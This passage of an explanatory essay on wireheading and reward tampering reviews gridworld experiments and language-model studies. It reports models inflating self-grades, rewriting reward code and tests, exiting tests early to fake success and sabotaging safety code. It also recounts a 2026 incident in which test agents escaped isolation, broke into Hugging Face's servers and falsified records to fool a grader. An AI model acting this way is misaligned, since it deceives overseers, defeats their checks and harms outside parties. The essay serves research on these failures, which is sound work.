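|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0.82 |
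| No reset available | 20 of 20 | – | 0.90 |

On the smaller grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, it would press once and then solve the task. PPO instead pressed about 27 times per episode, lost about 0.27 of its reward to penalties, and rarely solved the task. At a penalty of 0.1, every run solved it, although learning took longer than in a world without the reset. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed at that level. PPO's behavior changes somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, but Metoyer tested no penalties in that range.

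A penalty for tampering works only if the training program can detect the tampering. In this world it can, because the reset is a labelled action. To penalize a robot for jamming its battery gauge, the program would need some other way to detect the jam, and the robot might interfere with that too.

### How far the results reach

Metoyer wrote down predictions before most of the experiments and reports all 94, grouped into 23 hypotheses. Nine of the hypotheses failed. For example, a formula meant to predict when agents would keep dropping and retrieving the key did not work, and that behaviour did not carry over to the second task as predicted. Metoyer also expected many agents to learn the task and then forget it because of the reset. Only 7 runs showed this, so Metoyer changed the explanation of the collapse from forgetting to never learning. Metoyer proposed the explanation based on random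 pressing after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

The predictions are weaker evidence than they would be if they had been filed in a public registry. Metoyer recorded a digital fingerprint of each file from the third round of experiments onwards, so readers can check that a file matches its fingerprint, but the dates are self-reported. The calculations that compare solutions with the ceiling came after the experiments. One author did all the work, using two small worlds, 20 runs in most settings and essentially one configuration of PPO. That configuration includes a small bonus for random behaviour. The failed agents were almost random, so a different bonus might change the outcome, but Metoyer did not try one.

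One clear failure refutes the idea that a ceiling on reward makes tampering harmless, but it doesn't show how often other learners would fail or whether a larger network would find the better policy. The needs in Metoyer's world also have no effect on what the agent can do. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a simulation of agents that can respond to each other's needs, makes a more lifelike assumption. Its agents have a "vulnerable" body, so they become less able to look after themselves as their internal condition worsens. If such an agent reset only the gauge of its condition, its body would still fail, as Hutter expected of a robot on "drugs".

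### Rewards chosen by search

Metoyer designed the three needs by hand. Singh and colleagues had treated internal reward as the result of a search for the reward that best serves the designer, or evolution. In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer asked whether a reward found by such a search would also resist tampering. Each candidate reward had four needs, for a new view, a pickup, a drop and a change to a door or box. Three numbers set how much each need counted, how far an event relieved it and how fast it grew back. Two search methods tried 240 candidates in all, and the whole search took 1,560 training runs on two tasks.

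The more sophisticated method, an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, chose a reward that helped agents do better than the task reward alone on a harder version of KeyCorridor not used in the search. They still solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents with the earlier reward, which Metoyer had designed by hand for that task's key and door, solved it in all 20.

Metoyer then retrained agents in DoorKey with the chosen reward and a free reset. Their average success over training was 0.14, compared with 0.83 without the reset and lower than with the task reward alone. Before the search began, Metoyer had predicted in a public, timestamped repository that success would collapse if the chosen reward had a positive starting drive, and the drive was 0.64. The search could also have chosen rewards with negative weights, and if the starting drive had been negative, pressing the reset at the start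 would have reduced the agent's reward. But the search did not include the reset, so it did not favour rewards that would discourage pressing it. The experiment does not show what a search that included the reset would find.

### The noisy television

The ceiling in Metoyer's experiments comes from the form of the reward, and other internal rewards have no ceiling. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) studied agents that earn reward whenever they fail to predict what they will see next, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. The researchers put a television in the agent's maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent can't predict the next picture, so every change of channel earns more reward, however long the agent has been watching.

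Accounts of what happened differ. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes an agent that stops moving and learns to switch channels forever. Metoyer says that Burda and colleagues reported that the television drastically slowed learning, but that agents sometimes still came to pursue the maze's external reward.

The agent in front of the television leaves its reward function and sensors intact, so by Everitt and colleagues' definitions it is gaming its reward rather than tampering with it. But it controls when its own input changes, which makes it similar to an agent with a delusion box. The television also differs from Metoyer's reset in what an ideal agent would do. If the reward for curiosity is large enough and never runs out, the best policy is to keep changing channels, so a better optimiser would do worse at the task.

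The effect can be much smaller. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested PPO with a bonus for unfamiliar observations in a grid with a noisy television in one room. The noise lowered the agent's success rate by about 11%, and that of SGCRL, a method that learns to reach a given goal, by about 8%. The agent with the bonus spent two to four times as long in the television room, so the drop in its success rate greatly understates how much it was distracted.

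Schmidhuber's reward for improvement in prediction avoids this trap in principle, but a program has to estimate the improvement from limited data. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares several such rewards in a world where some cells are random. A reward for raw prediction error fails completely. One of Schmidhuber's early designs, which rewards the drop in error after a single update, can do worse than wandering at random. The update fits the network more closely to the noisy picture it has just seen, so the error drops and the program earns a reward without learning anything. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes another reward for learning progress and describes exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. Researchers still use the agent-controlled version of the noisy television as a test. In *CIG* (2026), for example, one action fills part of the agent's view with new random content.

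Planners can fall into the same trap. Aslanides started three knowledge-seeking agents next to a tile that produced random observations. Two of them valued observations they had considered unlikely, so they stayed to watch the noise. The third valued only reducing its uncertainty about which world it was in, so it ignored the tile and explored normally. Ring and Orseau's original knowledge-seeking agent would also be attracted to the noise.

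In the ordinary maze, the dispenser was the only source of randomness, so the two surprise-seeking agents stayed there once they found it. On average, they collected more reward than the agent designed to maximise reward. Aslanides had expected the reward maximiser to do at least as well as any other agent with the same beliefs. He more than tripled the number of futures its planner simulated, got a similar result, and left the question open.

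## Language models: controlled experiments and incidents in use

In a grid world, the experimenter knows which line of code produces the reward, and the agent usually receives it as a number after every step. A large language model may complete a whole task without receiving any such number. Whether it has a reward, and where that reward is, depends on what its developers are doing with it at the time.

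### Where a language model's reward comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes an answer or carries out a task, and a separate program, the grader, scores the result. The grader might run tests on the model's code, compare its answer with a known solution, or use another neural network that predicts what people would prefer. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score doesn't have to appear in the text the model reads, which is one reason Turner doubts that such training produces an agent that aims at reward.

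The reward is external because the grader runs outside the network whose behaviour it scores. Two arrangements reduce this separation. If developers let a model judge its own answers and use its judgements as the reward, the model produces its own reward. A model that writes software also needs tools, such as a command line, which may run on the same machine as the grader.

| Situation | What produces the reward | What the model can affect |
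|---|---|---|
| Training with a separate grader | Software or people outside the model | Its own answer |
| Training on self-grades | The model's own output | The reward itself |
| Training with tools on the grader's machine | Software within the model's reach | The grader's code, input or output |
| A test of a finished model | Nothing, unless training follows | A score that the developers read |
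| Ordinary use | Usually nothing | – |

A model that cheats on a test after training raises a score, not a reward, because the score doesn't change its parameters. It may still behave as it was trained to. Calling such cheating "wireheading" therefore assumes that the model treats the score as a reward.

### When a model's own grade sets its reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a condition under which controlling the reward beats doing the task. The agent's reward depends on an observation, while its designers care about the true state of the world. An action counts as task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing that state. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that some other action $a_w$ is available in every state and always gives an expected reward of 1. Suppose also that no task-focused action ever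 gives an expected reward above $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. If a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much, the best totals the agent can expect after taking $a_w$ or a task-focused action $a$ are

$$Q(s, a_w) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad Q(s, a) \le r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, so the best policy always chooses $a_w$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$, the expected total reward is 10 for an agent that always manipulates its reward, at most 9.8 for one that does the task once and then manipulates its reward from then on, and at most 8 for one that always does the task.

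This condition is strict because the manipulation has to work in every state, including any in which the owner has noticed it. Hutter's robot would not meet the condition if its owner could switch the robot off. A model whose own grade sets its reward meets the condition, because it writes an answer $y$ and a grade $g$, the reward is $g$, and nothing prevents it from always writing $g = 1$.

Africa and Ting tested this with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, solve single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting measured a summary's accuracy by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. Each run used REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples. The experiment compared three set-ups, and the table gives approximate results for summarisation.

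| Set-up | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | no | an outside measure | reward and accuracy both near 0.20 |
| Honest | yes | an outside measure | self-grades exceed accuracy by 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | yes | the self-grade | self-grades exceed accuracy by 0.92 |

In the Selfgrade runs with Llama, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. The Honest runs are the more useful comparison because they use the same prompts and differ only in what determines the reward. More than half of the 0.92 gap appears in these runs, even though a high grade brings no reward. The remaining 0.37 comes from linking the grade to the reward, partly through higher grades and perhaps partly through worse summaries. On film reviews, the gap in the Selfgrade runs was only about 0.20. In the Honest runs, it was close to zero or negative for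 both film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear.

The condition predicts the high grades but not the poor summaries. Under Selfgrade, a good summary and a bad one earn the same reward if both are graded 1, so the reward favors neither. Training reinforces the answer and the grade together, so any answer that happens to precede a high grade becomes more likely. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat accuracy and inflation as additive sources of reward. But accuracy earned no reward in this set-up, so Mistral may have kept some of the ability it started with.

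REINFORCE would also raise the models' grades whether or not the models understood that the grades were rewards. The result is wireheading in the sense that the models raised their own reward signal without doing better work. But they didn't have to find or break anything, because the designers had made the signal one of the models' ordinary outputs.

Keeping self-grades out of the reward removes this incentive. However, Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model that understood how people use its grades could still inflate them to influence whether its developers release it.

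### When a model can reach the grading code

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, ran an early test of whether a language model would rewrite its own reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a new task and access to a mock-up of the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A comparison model not trained on the series never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Training the model not to cheat on the easier tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

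These models are now several generations old, and later work has moved from mock-ups to real training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable, and the model learned to use the tricks routinely. One trick ended the test program early with the code that signals success. This overwrites the grader's output, so it is wireheading in the strict sense. Another returned an object that counted as equal to any value the test compared it with, which gives an intact grader false input.

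The effects went beyond programming tests. When the researchers asked the model to help with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in ordinary conversation but not in all tasks that involved using tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting was simpler and worked better. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. What a language model learns from tampering therefore depends partly on how the surrounding text describes the tampering, whereas AIXI's choices depend only on the rewards it expects.

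Because the model had read about the tricks beforehand, the study does not show how often a model would discover them unaided. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that found its own way to cheat when asked to recreate a software package. It used a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface to reach the original package, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. The agent broke through a security barrier but left the grader's code, input and signal intact. This is specification gaming by the definitions used for the grid worlds, even though it did more damage than many kinds of tampering would.

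### Safety gridworlds as text

The models in these experiments had all trained in settings that rewarded cheating. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) also tested models with no extra training. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments from 2017, into text. In each of the five that test for a flawed reward, the program records both the reward the agent observes and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible actions but did not explain the goal or how to earn reward. Four models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

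In the only environment that tests for tampering, the agent waters tomatoes. If it uses a bucket on the grid, every tomato looks watered, so the reward function receives false input.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

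Çağatan and Zhao say the gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with exploiting the false view. But GPT-5-mini collected only about a quarter of the observed reward available, so it did not exploit the bucket consistently. The models had not been told what the tomatoes or the bucket were for, so some may have used the bucket by accident.

Another of the environments tests whether an agent will avoid a tile that might switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score of about 41 because it didn't avoid the tile, but the score was misleading. Its written reasoning shows that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect, and after being switched off it concluded that it had picked the object up.

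Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. These did not include the tomato garden, so the experiment could test for specification gaming but not tampering. Their training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that earned more reward than the others. In a boat race, the agent earns reward for entering certain tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single tile. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Before training, the same models scored low on both measures, with no such gap.

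Where the researchers gave more detailed feedback on individual steps or a longer record of past moves, neither prevented this kind of failure. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed it. A small bonus for random behaviour had no effect, and a larger one made the models write nonsense. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models settle on an obvious source of reward before they try the intended behaviour.

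Their own figures suggest a simpler explanation for the boat race. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without extra training and had a hidden score of about 48, but its observed reward was only about 24, barely more than the 22 that the trained models earned by stepping back and forth. Even if a model had tried a full lap, this small difference would have given GRPO little basis for reinforcing it. Metoyer's learners, by contrast, missed a solution that would have earned them much more.

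### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning, and on the messages they exchanged.

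The test, ExploitGym, measures skill in computer security. Each agent must use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the specified way. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these.

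OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions, and about 1,200 of them sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to make an illegitimate flag appear legitimate. METR describes the attack on Hugging Face as an outgrowth of this search. About 700 agents took part, hoping to find records of other test runs or clues about how the grader worked.

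The agents were mistaken about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Breaking into another company's systems did not improve their scores. By 13 July, the end of the period METR studied, they had not found a general way to fool the grader.

### Wireheading, reward tampering or neither?

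The agents did several different things, and no single term covers them all.

| What the agents did or tried to do | How it fits the definitions |
|---|---|
| Worked out flags without solving the tasks | Specification gaming, if they submitted the flags |
| Falsified records of their own actions | Attempted tampering with the input of a grader they imagined |
| Looked for ways to interfere with the grading process | Attempted reward tampering |
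| Broke into Hugging Face | Neither, but a search for information that might help with both |

METR found falsified actions in at least 96 of the agents' records. All the cases it noticed were small trials of the technique, and it could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones. The agents' stated reason was always to mislead the automated grader, not people.

None of this was wireheading in the strict sense, because the agents were taking a test with no reward signal to raise, and each run ended before the grader scored it. The terms "gaming" and "tampering" also apply only if the test score is treated as the reward. Majha and colleagues' causal graphs would not predict the break-in, because Hugging Face's servers had no effect on the score.

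Cohen's argument about the camera comes closer, because it concerns an agent that investigates the source of its reward. The agents at OpenAI had a wrong hypothesis about their grader and put great effort into learning more about it. Some arranged to send the others information about the grader after their own runs had ended. But Cohen's agent experiments to increase its own future reward, whereas an agent whose run had ended could gain nothing from what the others learned.

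### What the incident can show about motive

METR looked for motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
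| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed to be interested mainly in the grader and about 30% mainly in solutions or records. METR therefore judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the grader. OpenAI instead calls the search for solutions online "a primary driver". The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since OpenAI also says that many agents were still going days after they had found the right flag because of what they believed about the grader. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the most common motives, so the ranking depends on fine judgements about which came first. AI agents made those judgements, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. The investigators also used one of the two models that took part in the attack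 to do the analysis.

The figures also contain less independent evidence than a sample of 100 suggests. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and they read one another's messages, so a reason that one agent proposed could spread to hundreds. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, METR studied only ones that had used the message board, so the figures can't show how an agent with a solvable task, or one that never found the board, would have behaved.

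The records make it unlikely that these agents misunderstood their task. Unlike the model that mistook the switch-off tile for a prize, they often recognised that they were doing something their instructions did not allow. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, but such refusals were rare.

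A post on Redwood Research's blog describes the agents as "score-seeking", meaning they pursue a high score from whatever grader they face, regardless of their instructions or the consequences. A reader replied that this motive is inferred from behaviour, not observed. A commenter on another post, by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, offered a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and deceiving the grader became a useful way to do so. The falsified records count against this explanation if "the task" means what the instructions asked for, because a fake record brings an agent no closer to using the specified weakness. If the task just means passing the test, the two explanations are almost the same.

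Some agents also risked ruining their own results to gather information for the others. This is hard to reconcile with an agent that cares only about its own score, but many of them believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an illegitimate flag. One wrote before a risky experiment, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training in which it deliberately let agents work together.

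Training may also explain why the model looked for the grader. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to search for hidden files or evaluation code had become more common, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. On Turner's account, an agent could look for the grader because similar searches had been rewarded before, without planning to maximise anything. An agent that did plan to maximise its score would also look for the grader, so the search alone doesn't show whether the agent had such a plan.

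Telling the agents the truth about the grader would distinguish score-seeking from habit. A score-seeking agent would submit its flag and stop, while an agent acting out of habit might keep searching. An agent that cared about the assigned task would instead keep looking for a legitimate solution or report that there was none. METR could not run this test on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident.
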